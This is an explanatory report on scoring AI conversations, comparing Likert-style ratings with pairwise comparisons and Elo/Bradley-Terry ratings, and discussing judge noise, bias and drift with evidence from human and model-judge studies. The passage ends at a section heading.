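# Scoring AI conversations with Elo ratings and Likert scales: pairwise comparison, judge drift and how to handle both

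## Scores, comparisons and judges: the basic ideas

Dialogue evaluation measures how well an AI system holds a conversation. Unlike a maths problem, a conversation has no answer key, so a judge, either a person or another language model, has to read it and give a verdict. In absolute scoring, which some papers call pointwise scoring, the judge marks each conversation on its own, usually on a short scale such as 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two conversations or replies, and a statistical method turns many of these choices into a rating for each system. The best-known ratings of this kind are Elo ratings, which come from chess.

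People who run these evaluations often say that judges are more consistent when they compare than when they score. There is some truth in this, but how much depends on the kind of inconsistency.

### Two replies to an upset user

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel useless after their fourth job rejection this month. Chatbot A replies that this sounds exhausting and asks how the interview went. Chatbot B offers half a sentence of sympathy, then lists six ways to improve a CV. A judge using absolute scoring might give A a 4 and B a 3, while a judge making a pairwise comparison just picks A.

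The scores contain more information than the pick. They place both replies in the decent range, whereas the judge would also pick A if A deserved a 5 and B a 1, or if both replies were dreadful and A slightly less so. But a judge who gives scores needs a private standard for what counts as a 4 and has to keep it steady over hundreds of conversations, while a judge who compares needs only the two replies on the screen.

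Many people would prefer reply A, but someone with another interview in the morning might reasonably prefer the CV tips. Dialogue quality means how good a conversation with an AI system is on criteria such as engagement, empathy or helpfulness, and none of these has a single right answer. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example of the question "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share hardly any words. A program that checks replies against a reference answer is therefore a poor guide to what people think of them.

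Another way to avoid judges would be to watch what users do. That works for a system that books plane tickets, because the user either gets the ticket or doesn't. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that open conversation has no such natural measure of success. Developers have tried counting how long people talk to a chatbot and how often they come back, but Roller and colleagues think these counts reflect how habit-forming the chatbot is more than how good the conversation was. The rejected job applicant might keep typing for an hour because chatbot A is comforting or because it hasn't helped yet.

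### What the steps of a scale mean

Likert-style scales are named after Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist who in 1932 had people rate their approval of various statements on a five-point scale and then combined the answers. Strictly, the Likert scale is the combined total, but AI researchers use the name more loosely. In this report, a Likert-style scale is any short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, on which a judge rates quality or agreement with a statement.

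The ratings on a Likert scale are in order, but the distances between them may not be equal. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) gives the example of a six-point fluency scale, where the distance from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" need not match the distance from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent". With the upset user, a reply that moves from 1 to 2 might go from cruel to merely useless, while one that moves from 4 to 5 might go from kind to a bit kinder. An average counts both improvements as one point.

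The alternative is to assume that the judge sorts a continuous impression of quality into bins, and to estimate the boundaries between the bins from the data. Howcroft and Rieser simulated experiments and found that an analysis that respected only the order of the steps detected real differences between systems about as well with 50 texts as the usual equal-step analysis did with 100. The simulated ratings came from the same kind of bin model that they recommend, which presumably helped the order-based analysis. They also cite an earlier survey in which up to 84% of papers with Likert scales made the mistake of treating the steps as equal.

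### People and models as judges

A human grader may be an expert, an ordinary user of the chatbot or, very often, a crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade. The prompt in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a paper on how the costs of safety training differ between languages, is fairly typical. It contains the user's message, the replies of assistants A and B, an instruction to act as an impartial judge, and a list of criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and concision. It excludes writing style. The model then chooses one of five verdicts, from A being significantly better, through a tie, to B being significantly better. A comparison can therefore have steps too, and, as with a Likert-style scale, there is no guarantee that they are equal.

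To see whether a model could stand in for human judges, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared scores from OpenAI's o3 with those of 468 crowdworkers. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to run their own lives. The crowdworkers assessed 900 replies, with about five assessments per reply. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, o3 reached 0.583 against the average human score, while the typical crowdworker reached only 0.320 against the average of the other crowdworkers.

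That's a respectable result for the model, though some of the gap must come from individual crowdworkers being erratic. It doesn't show whether the crowd's average was right, and the researchers did not regard crowdworkers as a source of ground truth. When the researchers read through the disagreements themselves, they tended to side with the model, but the same team had designed the grading, so this shouldn't be given too much weight.

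### Noise, bias and drift

When two verdicts on the same reply disagree, there are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Noise is a judge's random disagreement with itself. A judge might give the same reply from chatbot A a 4 on Monday, a 3 on Tuesday and a 4 on Wednesday, for no apparent reason. Model judges are noisy too, because a language model normally picks its words with some randomness. Averaging more verdicts reduces noise, since the errors go in both directions and tend to cancel.

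Bias is a constant tilt. A harsh judge might mark every reply a point lower than other judges would, and collecting a thousand more marks from that judge will only give a very precise estimate that is a point too low. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) contains a striking case. Two model judges scored the helpfulness of the same systems from 1 to 10. A judge called AUTO-J gave the original system an average of 5.56, and GPT-4 gave it 8.62. For a version trained to decline questions that it couldn't answer, the averages were 5.54 and 8.61. Anyone who set an AUTO-J score beside a GPT-4 score would see a gap of three points that has nothing to do with the systems. Anyone who stayed with one judge would conclude, whichever judge it was, that the training had cost almost no helpfulness. (Two judges that were simply unable to see a difference would also have agreed on this, so the agreement is only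 modest evidence that the conclusion is true.)

A judge's severity is how harsh or lenient the judge is overall. This bias is easy to deal with because it cancels out when the same judge rates both systems. Howcroft and Rieser distinguish raters who give higher or lower marks on average from raters who systematically prefer one system to another. The second kind of bias remains even when the same judge rates both systems. For example, a judge who prefers long replies will favour the CV tips in both absolute scores and pairwise comparisons.

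Drift is a change in the tilt over time, so that the judge would now score the same material differently. Suppose a judge marks chatbot A in January and chatbot B in June, and has become half a point stricter in between. B's marks will be half a point too low, and no one could tell from the marks alone. To tell drift from noise, we need to have the judge mark some of the January conversations again in June. The differences are noise if the new marks scatter around the old average, but if the average has moved, the judge has drifted.

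The judge's extra strictness in June would not have affected a pairwise comparison, because it applies to both replies. But suppose the judge has also come to value practical advice more than sympathy. The pick then switches from A to B, even though neither chatbot has changed. Comparison removes the effect of a change in severity but not of a change in taste, so the claim that comparisons are more consistent is much more likely to hold for severity.

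### From handwriting to chatbots

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote about people comparing weights, shades of grey, children's drawings and specimens of handwriting. He started from the observation that the same person, looking at the same pair on different occasions, doesn't always give the same answer. This inconsistency makes it possible to estimate how far apart two items are, even though the observer only states a preference. If one specimen of handwriting beats another 55 times in 100, the two must be close in quality, and if it wins 90 times they must be further apart. If it wins every time, the results show which specimen is better but not by how much.

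Thurstone also saw that moods matter less in comparisons, because an observer in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens. He noted an opposite effect, in which a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse than it would alone and so exaggerates the difference. He expected this contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting. It may be slight for conversations too, but that would need testing.

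To pool many people's verdicts on one scale, Thurstone also had to assume that the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the specimens. This is harder to accept for chatbots, because users who want sympathy and users who want CV tips are split in this way. A single rating will average the two groups and may describe neither. Looking back on his work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still provides checks of internal consistency. For instance, if the distances from A to B and from B to C don't add up to the distance from A to C, something is wrong with the idea of a single scale.

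The Bradley-Terry model is now the standard way to get ratings from comparisons. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, but the field then saw little activity until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. It fits all the ratings at once from all the comparisons, regardless of their order in time. It assumes a different shape for the noise than Thurstone's approach does, but the two usually give very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and explains why someone might prefer Bradley-Terry.

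Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed his ratings for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted them in 1960. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising. The difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to take about 64% of the available game points, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Only the difference is meaningful, so a rating of 1200 doesn't by itself show that a player is good or that a chatbot is kind. Elo ratings for AI conversations also depend on a judge to pick the winner, which is an important difference from chess, where the rules determine the result.

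Before 2019, according to Li and colleagues, dialogue researchers mostly used two evaluation methods. In the single-turn A/B test, a judge reads the history of a human conversation and chooses between two candidates for the next reply. This test is cheap, and a judge's severity doesn't affect it, but it can't reveal that a chatbot repeats itself over a whole conversation. In the other method, a person chats with the system and then gives the whole chat a Likert score. In a 2018 competition called ConvAI2, for example, people answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale of 1 to 4, with 100 conversations for each of nine systems. Such scores cover the full conversation, but they cost more. Annotators also differ in how high they mark and how widely they spread their marks, so real differences often fail to reach statistical significance. The first systems that annotators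 see influence their later marks, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Li and colleagues proposed combining the strengths of both methods by showing judges two whole conversations side by side.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic made early use of Elo scores in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers randomised which model appeared as "A" and which as "B", in case people favoured a position, and slowed the faster model to match the slower one so that speed wouldn't reveal which was which. From about 6,000 choices, they estimated one Elo score per model. Up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each fourfold increase in size raised the score by a roughly equal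 amount, but the step from 13 to 52 billion hardly raised it.

Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the judging, because the workers had only simple instructions and a reason to hurry. This is plausible, since pairwise comparison doesn't help a judge who can't see the difference between two responses. But the ratings would have looked the same if the largest model was in fact no better to talk to than the second largest.

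Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), again fitted Elo scores to crowdworkers' choices. It also included a second set of scores for the same comparisons, with a preference model (a model trained to predict what people will prefer) making the choices instead. Readers could then see how much the ratings depended on who was judging.

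Chatbot Arena opened the method to the public in May 2023. Visitors to the website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. By December, Arena had collected more than 130,000 votes on over 45 models. It had also switched from chess-style updating to the Bradley-Terry model, on the grounds that most language models, unlike chess players, do not change over time. Models that a company hosts on its own servers are an exception, because the company can change them without notice. This also applies to hosted models used as judges.

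Because of the switch, Arena rated two versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June replacement scored 1152, a 49-point gap that corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. Users may have preferred the older version, or the gap may have reflected its having left the site at the end of June. It had never faced the newer models, and the voters or their questions might have changed since then. The Arena team put the older version back online to find out. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which is evidence against a change in the voters explaining the whole gap.

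## Choosing what to ask human graders

Human graders can either score each conversation or choose the better of two. The usual advice is to ask for choices, because people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on a scale. Most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing what either weighs. Graders who choose also don't need their own standard for what each score means.

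Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this outside dialogue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They gave seven small tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers, such as the fraction of a box that a circle fills, or to pick the larger of two items. To mark both groups in the same way, they converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two neighbouring items had the higher number.

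The workers who chose between two items made fewer errors on all seven tasks than those who gave each item a number. They were wrong 6% of the time against 18% when comparing circles, and 17% against 46% when comparing distances between cities, where 46% is barely better than guessing. The gap is surprising at first, because two numbers already imply a choice. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Choosing was also faster, although some of the time saved must come from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

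Five of the tasks had true answers, which conversations don't have. In the other two, workers judged advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, and "error" meant that they contradicted each other. Those two tasks are the most like judging a chatbot, and the advantage there was small, with error rates of 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results.

Shah and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy is lost because a choice carries less information than a score. If graders share *n* scores evenly among *d* items, and σ is the typical error of one score, the average squared error in an item's estimated quality is *d*σ²/*n*. For choices, under Thurstone's model, the error is also proportional to *d*/*n*, but σ is now the noise in a comparison, and there is an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Choices therefore give more accurate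 estimates when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. The upper and lower bounds on the extra factor are much too far apart to show how much less noisy choices must be, so Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial on items whose true values are known.

### Alexa users and two experts

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied how reliable chatbot users' ratings are. They used 3,608 spoken conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. At the end of each conversation, the customer rated how likely they were to talk to it again on a scale of 1 to 5. By far the most common rating was 5, given by 44% of customers. An expert then read 50 of these top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

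Two researchers also compared about 400 pairs of conversations and judged after which one the user would be more likely to come back. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their judgments often conflicted with the customers' scores. When the two scores in a pair were one point apart, the researchers preferred the lower-scored conversation 45% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The disagreement fell to 38% for a gap of two points, 22% for three and 16% for four.

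A one-point gap between two strangers' ratings means almost nothing. It's harder to credit the experts' agreement to the comparison format, because the judges changed along with the question. The ratings came from thousands of untrained customers who gave one each, while the comparisons came from two researchers, one of whom had spent over a year on an Alexa Prize team. To separate the effect of format from that of expertise, we would need to know how well the same two researchers agree when they give scores. The experts also weren't necessarily right, since a customer who has just spent ten turns talking about films may know better than a reader of the transcript whether they want to do it again.

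The more convincing argument for pairwise comparison is that so many conversations get a 5. If 44% get the top score, the scores can't rank those conversations against each other, even if customers rate honestly. Liang and colleagues mention that Amazon's team saw this in internal studies, where users gave several conversations the same score but still had a clear order of preference among them, which pairwise comparison would have captured.

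In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each text in three ways, though the texts were translations instead of conversations. The translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of the two was better and whether by a lot. From Chinese to English, their agreement about which translation was better (again with 0 as chance) was 0.218 when they marked one at a time, 0.251 when they marked two side by side and 0.238 when they only chose the better one. From English to German, it was 0.235, 0.359 and 0.240.

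Asking only for a preference is the closest of the three methods to what most chatbot evaluations do. It gained almost nothing, though it cost about a third less than marking errors. Seeing two translations together helped most when the translators also had to mark the errors. In Chinese-to-English translation, when both translations contained the same error, they marked it in the same place 68% of the time if they saw the translations side by side, compared with 27% if they saw them separately. All of these agreement figures are low, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately chose systems of similar quality.

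### Five methods, four chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports the most useful experiment on dialogue itself, which tried five evaluation methods with crowdworkers.

- After each message, the worker sees a reply from each of two chatbots and picks one, and the conversation continues from there.
- The worker reads two finished conversations between a person and a chatbot, and picks the better chatbot.
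- The worker does the same with "self-chats", in which each chatbot has talked to itself.
- The worker chats with one chatbot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- At the end of that chat, the worker also scores the chatbot from 1 to 5.

The chatbots are now obsolete, so the results are useful for studying how people judge, not for learning which chatbot was better. BlenderBot3B had 2.7 billion parameters and a rule that every reply had to be at least 20 tokens (word pieces) long. Smith and colleagues compared it with the same model without the length rule, a version with only 90 million parameters, and a model of the same size trained on Reddit but not further trained on dialogue. They expected BlenderBot3B to win all three comparisons, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. To get win rates from the methods that show one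 chatbot at a time, they drew ratings of BlenderBot3B and the other chatbot at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B's was higher.

BlenderBot3B's win rates, in per cent, were:

| Contrast | Question | Choice at each turn | Choice between whole chats | Choice between self-chats | Marks at each turn | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Preferred | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
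| Length | More human | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| Length | More interesting | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Size | Preferred | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Size | More human | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| Size | More interesting | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| Fine-tuning | Preferred | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning | More human | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
| Fine-tuning | More interesting | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

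No method is best overall. Choosing at each turn was far better at picking out the chatbot without dialogue training, probably because its replies often made little sense, which people notice at once when it is answering something they have just typed. The 93% is partly due to Smith and colleagues giving each conversation to whichever chatbot won more turns. If every turn counts equally, the figure is 82%. Choosing at each turn and choosing between whole conversations were the two best methods on length.

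In all six rows outside the length contrast, the plain score at the end separated the chatbots more than either kind of choice between whole conversations. I wouldn't rely on the exact sizes of these gaps, because each chatbot had only about 68 end scores. The scorers had also talked to the chatbot themselves, while the people choosing between whole conversations were reading someone else's chat or a chatbot's chat with itself. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing is always more sensitive.

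When graders were asked at each turn in the size comparison, BlenderBot3B won only 26% of the preference choices on the first turn, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often than the smaller model. Smith and colleagues left the first turn out of the turn-by-turn win rates in the table. Workers' marks for later turns predicted their end scores better than their marks for earlier turns did. A chatbot that starts badly and recovers may therefore look better in an end score than in a count of the turns it won.

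Smith and colleagues found that the marks and the end scores both depended heavily on the day they were collected, as the usual argument predicts. This may have been because different workers took part on different days, which would not be drift in any one judge. The researchers therefore tested all four chatbots at the same time, which also benefits the win rates in the table.

Smith and colleagues also measured how much each method's win rate varied between 45-minute blocks of work. The standard deviation was 14 to 16 percentage points for end scores, 6 to 9 for choices between self-chats and 8 to 11 for choices at each turn. Much of this gap comes from sample size. By my arithmetic, 45 minutes yields roughly 40 choices between whole conversations, and with 40 choices, chance alone would give the win rate a standard deviation of about 8 points. The same time yields only about a dozen end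 scores for a chatbot, since each one requires a whole chat. When they reduced the turn-by-turn choices to one winner per conversation, the standard deviation rose to 13 to 24 points, about the same as for end scores or higher. Choices were therefore steadier per hour of work, but this doesn't show that a single choice is steadier than a single score.

### Why length stands out side by side

The length comparison was the only one in which every pairwise method distinguished the chatbots better than every method of rating them individually, and the margin was wide. When workers saw one chatbot at a time, they rated 70% of replies favourably on the preference question for the version with the length rule and 71% for the version without it. When they saw replies from both versions together, they chose the version with longer replies in 67% of turns after the first.

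Smith and colleagues suggest that a side-by-side view makes a difference in length much more obvious. A two-line reply looks adequate on its own but thin next to a five-line reply. A grader who is unsure can also quickly choose by length, without weighing what the replies say. The reasons workers typed fit this account. They used words like "information", "detailed" and "longer" for one version and "simple", "short" and "direct" for the other.

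This could mean that comparison is more sensitive or that it is more biased, and we can't tell which from the win rates. The longer replies may have been better, since even when replies were rated separately, workers marked 44% of the longer ones as interesting, against 35% of the shorter ones. But a real user sees only one reply. Someone upset about a job rejection who is content with two kind sentences gains nothing from a longer answer that would have won a side-by-side test. An evaluator who wants to know how people will feel about using a chatbot therefore has some reason to trust the separate scores here, even though they produce the less impressive win rates.

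### Scores that hold up

The arguments against scores apply mostly to short scales filled in by careless or one-off graders. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four ways of judging the readability and coherence of chatbot replies in 50 conversations, with 40 crowdworkers assigned to each. One group used a six-point Likert-style scale. Another ranked the replies from best to worst. A third gave each reply any number from 0 to 999, with a human-written reply set at 100 for comparison. The fourth did the same, but a formula set the human reply's value for each conversation.

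In Santhanam and Shaikh's study, the free numbers with a fixed 100 were the most reliable, at 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence, where 1 is perfect. Ranking got 0.75 and 0.80, no better than the Likert-style scale's 0.75 and 0.83. These figures ignore differences in how harshly graders score. When those differences were counted as disagreement, the Likert-style scale fell to 0.59 and 0.77, while ranking was unchanged because ranks don't reflect a grader's harshness.

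That result counts against the claim that choices are always more consistent, but it's weaker evidence for continuous scales than it looks. Scoring a reply relative to one worth 100 is already partly a comparison. The fixed number may also have pulled everyone's answers towards it, which would produce agreement without better judgement. I suspect this because reliability dropped to 0.83 and 0.81 when the value of the human reply varied. Also, with the fixed 100, a reply's readability and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.79, against 0.1 on the Likert-style scale, as if workers were giving nearly the same number twice.

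Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, used no reference reply. Each worker chatted with six chatbots and then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting," on a slider from 0 to 100. One of the six chatbots answered with random, scrambled sentences. If a worker didn't score it clearly lower than the others, Ji and colleagues discarded that worker's data. This removed 30% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second, which suggests that unfiltered crowd scores include many unreliable ratings.

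They then ran the whole experiment twice. Across ten chatbots, the overall scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. The correlation was 0.960 for fluency, 0.952 for interest, 0.951 for staying on topic, 0.936 for repetitiveness, 0.927 for fun and 0.899 for consistency, but only 0.646 for whether the chatbot seemed robotic. Individual workers agreed much less closely, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.7 for pairs of workers, but their errors largely cancelled out in the averages.

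A correlation near 1 is easier to get when some of the chatbots are much worse than others, as they were here. It also isn't affected by a change that moves every chatbot's score by the same amount. In the same experiment, the two runs agreed on only 82% of the verdicts about whether one chatbot was significantly better than another, though that is good for crowdwork.

### A harsh grader and a lenient one

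Ji and colleagues also adjusted the scores for each grader's habits before averaging them. The method is to subtract the grader's own average from each score and divide by the grader's own standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread. Suppose two graders score the same three conversations:

| Conversation | Harsh grader | Lenient grader | Either grader, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
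| A | 30 | 60 | −1 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 100 | +1 |

The harsh grader has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, while the lenient grader has an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. The two agree completely, although their raw scores are far apart. If we had only the lenient grader's score for A and the harsh grader's score for C, A would lead by 60 to 50, even though both graders think C is better. Standardising the scores puts C ahead by two standard deviations.

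Standardising only works if the graders see comparable material. If the lenient grader got three excellent conversations, the average of 80 was deserved, and subtracting it removes a real difference in quality. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by having each worker score a set of five ordinary chatbots and the dud. We can't standardise the Alexa ratings this way, because a customer who gives one rating has no useful average to subtract.

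Standardising also doesn't remove differences in taste. If a third person grading the same conversations wants practical advice and scores them 50, 40 and 30, their ranking will still be the reverse of the others'. A grader who became stricter halfway through will still be stricter in the second half, because standardising uses one average for both halves. And if someone gives scores of 79, 80 and 81 more or less at random, these become −1, 0 and +1, and have as much influence as the scores of a grader who saw real differences.

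Finally, standardising scores removes information about how good the chatbots are overall. If every chatbot in the test improves by 20 points, each grader's average also rises by 20, so the standardised scores stay the same. An evaluator who asked graders for scores to find out whether a chatbot is good enough should therefore keep the raw scores too.

### Machine translation tried both

Machine translation researchers have already debated, on a larger scale, whether judges should score outputs or compare them. Their annual competition, WMT, once had people score translations on five-point scales, but from 2007 its judges ranked five translations from best to worst instead. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) note in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* that ranking had produced more consistent judgements than scoring, which is the usual argument for comparison.

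The judges were not very consistent. In 2016, the competition turned their rankings into 569,287 pairwise verdicts. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an average kappa of only 0.357 for agreement between two judges on the same pair, and 0.529 for agreement between a judge's own verdicts on a pair they saw twice. A system could also look better than it was if its translations often happened to appear next to bad ones.

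Graham and colleagues also objected that a ranking can't show how much better the winner is or whether the whole field has improved since last year. They instead showed judges one translation at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100, standardised each judge's scores, and discarded judges who couldn't tell a translation from a deliberately damaged copy. With this method they estimated that the best systems had improved by about 10 points between 2007 and 2012. The same crowd scored translations from both years in the same batches, so the estimate didn't depend on judges keeping a steady standard for five years.

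The competition tried direct scores alongside ranking in 2016. The two methods' results correlated at between 0.920 and 0.997 across seven language directions, according to Graham (2016) in *Direct Assessment*, a talk at the conference. Graham estimated that direct scores might take about two and a half hours per system, compared with eight for ranking. Direct scores became the official method the next year (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017, *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*).

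The organisers had to average 15 people's scores to get a reliable score for a single sentence. Where they had too few scores, they converted them into pairwise choices and ignored any pair less than 25 points apart, much as Liang's results would suggest.

I think this precedent shows that scores can replace comparisons when there are plenty of scores and the graders pass a check. It doesn't show that scores are better for dialogue. The WMT judges were shown a correct human translation and only had to rate how well the machine's version expressed the same meaning, but someone grading a reply to an upset user has no correct reply to compare it with.

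### Human studies from 2026

Recent chatbot studies tend to use one format each, so they don't settle which format to use, but they do show how much agreement varies within a format. In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, 15 people compared each pair of replies and picked the more empathic or supportive one, with a kappa of 0.673. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people compared each pair of whole dialogues for user satisfaction, with a kappa of 0.189. They gave the same verdict only 47.4% of the time. Ties made up 22% of the ratings, and without them agreement rose to 65.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

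Judging a single reply on one quality is probably easier than judging two whole dialogues on satisfaction, and some of *HEART*'s pairs may have been unevenly matched. Both studies used comparisons, but that didn't prevent the second study's poor results.

Agreement on scores varies just as much. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn separately, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. But in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 chatbot responses and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.967, which is so high that the good and bad responses must have been easy to tell apart. Graders can also be consistent over time on a short scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), graders rated the similarity of pairs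 of replies from 1 to 5, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point, though similarity is probably easier to rate consistently than quality.

### Which to ask for

I would ask graders to choose between two versions of a chatbot when the goal is to pick one, such as when deciding whether to replace the current version, and especially when graders come and go or give only a few verdicts each. If the likely fault shows up in a single reply, graders should choose at each turn while they chat. If it builds up, as repetition does, they should compare whole conversations. When one version writes much longer replies than the other, I would also collect some separate scores for each, to check whether the preference holds when graders see only one version at a time.

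Scores make more sense than pairwise comparisons when the question is whether a chatbot is good enough, or how large an improvement is. They are also practical with many chatbots, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs. I'd have each grader score many conversations on a wide scale, include a deliberately bad conversation to catch careless graders, and test all the chatbots over the same days. If the results have to be comparable with last year's, this year's graders should also score some of last year's conversations.

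If it isn't clear which case applies, Shah's advice to run a small trial can work for dialogue too. Conversations have no true values, but it's easy to damage one slightly, for instance by making the chatbot forget something the user told it three turns earlier. The same graders can then score some damaged and undamaged conversations individually and compare others in pairs. The better format is the one that favours the undamaged version more often for the same amount of grading time. If the two perform about equally, I'd use scores, because we can work out choices from scores but not scores from choices.

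## Choosing what to ask a model judge

A model judge can grade thousands of conversations overnight, so the time and expense of each judgment matter less than they do with human judges. The choice between scores and comparisons still matters because a model judge's scores bunch on a few values, often near the top of the scale. Replies of different quality then get the same score.

### Where the score comes from

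A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. When the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5, the model therefore assigns a probability to each of the five digits, but the evaluator normally sees only the digit picked. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 0 it takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

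Suppose a judge scores the two replies to the upset job applicant, and its probabilities are as follows:

| Score | Chatbot A (sympathy) | Chatbot B (CV tips) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% |
| Likeliest score | 4 | 4 |
| Average score | 4.20 | 3.75 |

At temperature 0, the judge gives both replies a 4, although it leans towards A. If the prompt asks which reply is better, the judge can't give them both a 4, and even a slight lean can decide the answer. A comparison also shows the judge both replies together, so it can detect differences such as B never asking the applicant a question.

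A wider scale may help less than expected. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. It used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

The small number of values, which Landesberg blames for the ties, can't fully explain them. If GPT-5 had used 20 values equally often and at random, only 5% of pairs would have tied, so it must have given most answers to any one prompt the same few scores. Some of the answers were similar, since three of the four for each prompt came from the same Llama model, but the reference labels tied on only 16% of pairs. Another plausible reason is that GPT-5 learned from the writing of people, who tend to choose round numbers when they give marks out of 100.

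Scores bunch together most when every chatbot is good. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), a study of emotional support, found that strong models were hard to tell apart on empathy, human-likeness, consistency and safety when the simulated users were of average difficulty. As with the Alexa ratings, too many scores are near the top of the scale. Harder conversations may spread the scores out more than a longer scale would.

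### Breaking ties with a comparison

Landesberg studied best-of-N selection, where a system writes several replies to one message and sends the one that the judge rates highest. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, and compared scores from GPT-5, the judge, with quality labels that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation arose because some prompts get worse answers than others, according to both the scores and the labels, which doesn't help a system choose between answers to the same prompt. Selecting by score achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over picking at random.

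Landesberg then asked the same version of GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed. It called 4% of the pairs ties, compared with 60% when it scored the same answers separately. In 3,662 of the pairs, the scores had tied although the labels differed. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 66% when the labels were close and 94% when they were far apart.

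This is good evidence for comparisons, but the labels are only a stand-in for quality. Any bias GPT-5 shares with the labels would raise its measured accuracy.

The advantage also disappeared in a smaller test of choosing between four answers, where the judge compared all six possible pairs. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's scores achieved 80% of the possible improvement and its comparisons achieved 69%, even though the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, on 100 prompts, scores achieved 26% and comparisons 12%. These samples are small, and it's strange that GPT-5's scores achieved 80% here but only 21% in the main test. I wouldn't conclude that scores are better for choosing between four answers, but we also can't assume that the format that works better for pairs will work better for four.

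Ties matter less when the aim is to compare two chatbots on average. If the chatbots tie on two thirds of the prompts, the other third can still show which is better, although the evaluator will need more prompts. A better judge may also help. On a sample of 500 prompts, selecting by GPT-5.2's scores achieved 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 19% for Llama-3.3-70B's scores.

### Style and overall quality

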